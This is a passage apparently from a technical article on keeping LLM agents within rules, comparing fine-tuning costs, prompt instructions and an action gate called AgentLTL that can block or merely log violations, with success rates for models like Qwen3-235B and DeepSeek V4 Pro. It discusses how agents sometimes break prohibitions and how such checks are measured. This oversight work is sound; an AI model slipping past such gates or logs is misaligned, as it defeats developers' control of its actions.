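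Training takes more time, data and hardware at the start. Elkoussy and Perez needed about 317 hours on a small Nvidia computer to train a model with only four billion parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues used about 6,000 example replies and 7,500 further prompts, and their trained models wrote about 260 tokens of planning per reply. They estimate that models of 12 billion parameters or more would need at least 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A team that gets its model from a supplier may not be able to train it, or may have to repeat the training when the supplier releases a new model.

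An instruction may be enough when the model already tends to behave well or lacks only a piece of information. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning needed to be told that each step should happen once. In the version of the project with tool calls, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 96% of 50 runs with directives and 98% with the gate, which never refused a call.

Before deciding whether to block actions, a developer can add an instruction to the prompt and count how many actions a gate would have refused, because AgentLTL allows a rule to log violations without stopping them. If there are few violations and each is easy to reverse, blocking may not be worth the risk of refusing correct work. If an action must never happen, a log with no violations is weaker evidence that the instruction is enough. DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed all 180 prohibitions, but that is compatible with a true violation rate of 2%, which would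 make at least one violation likely over 50 opportunities.
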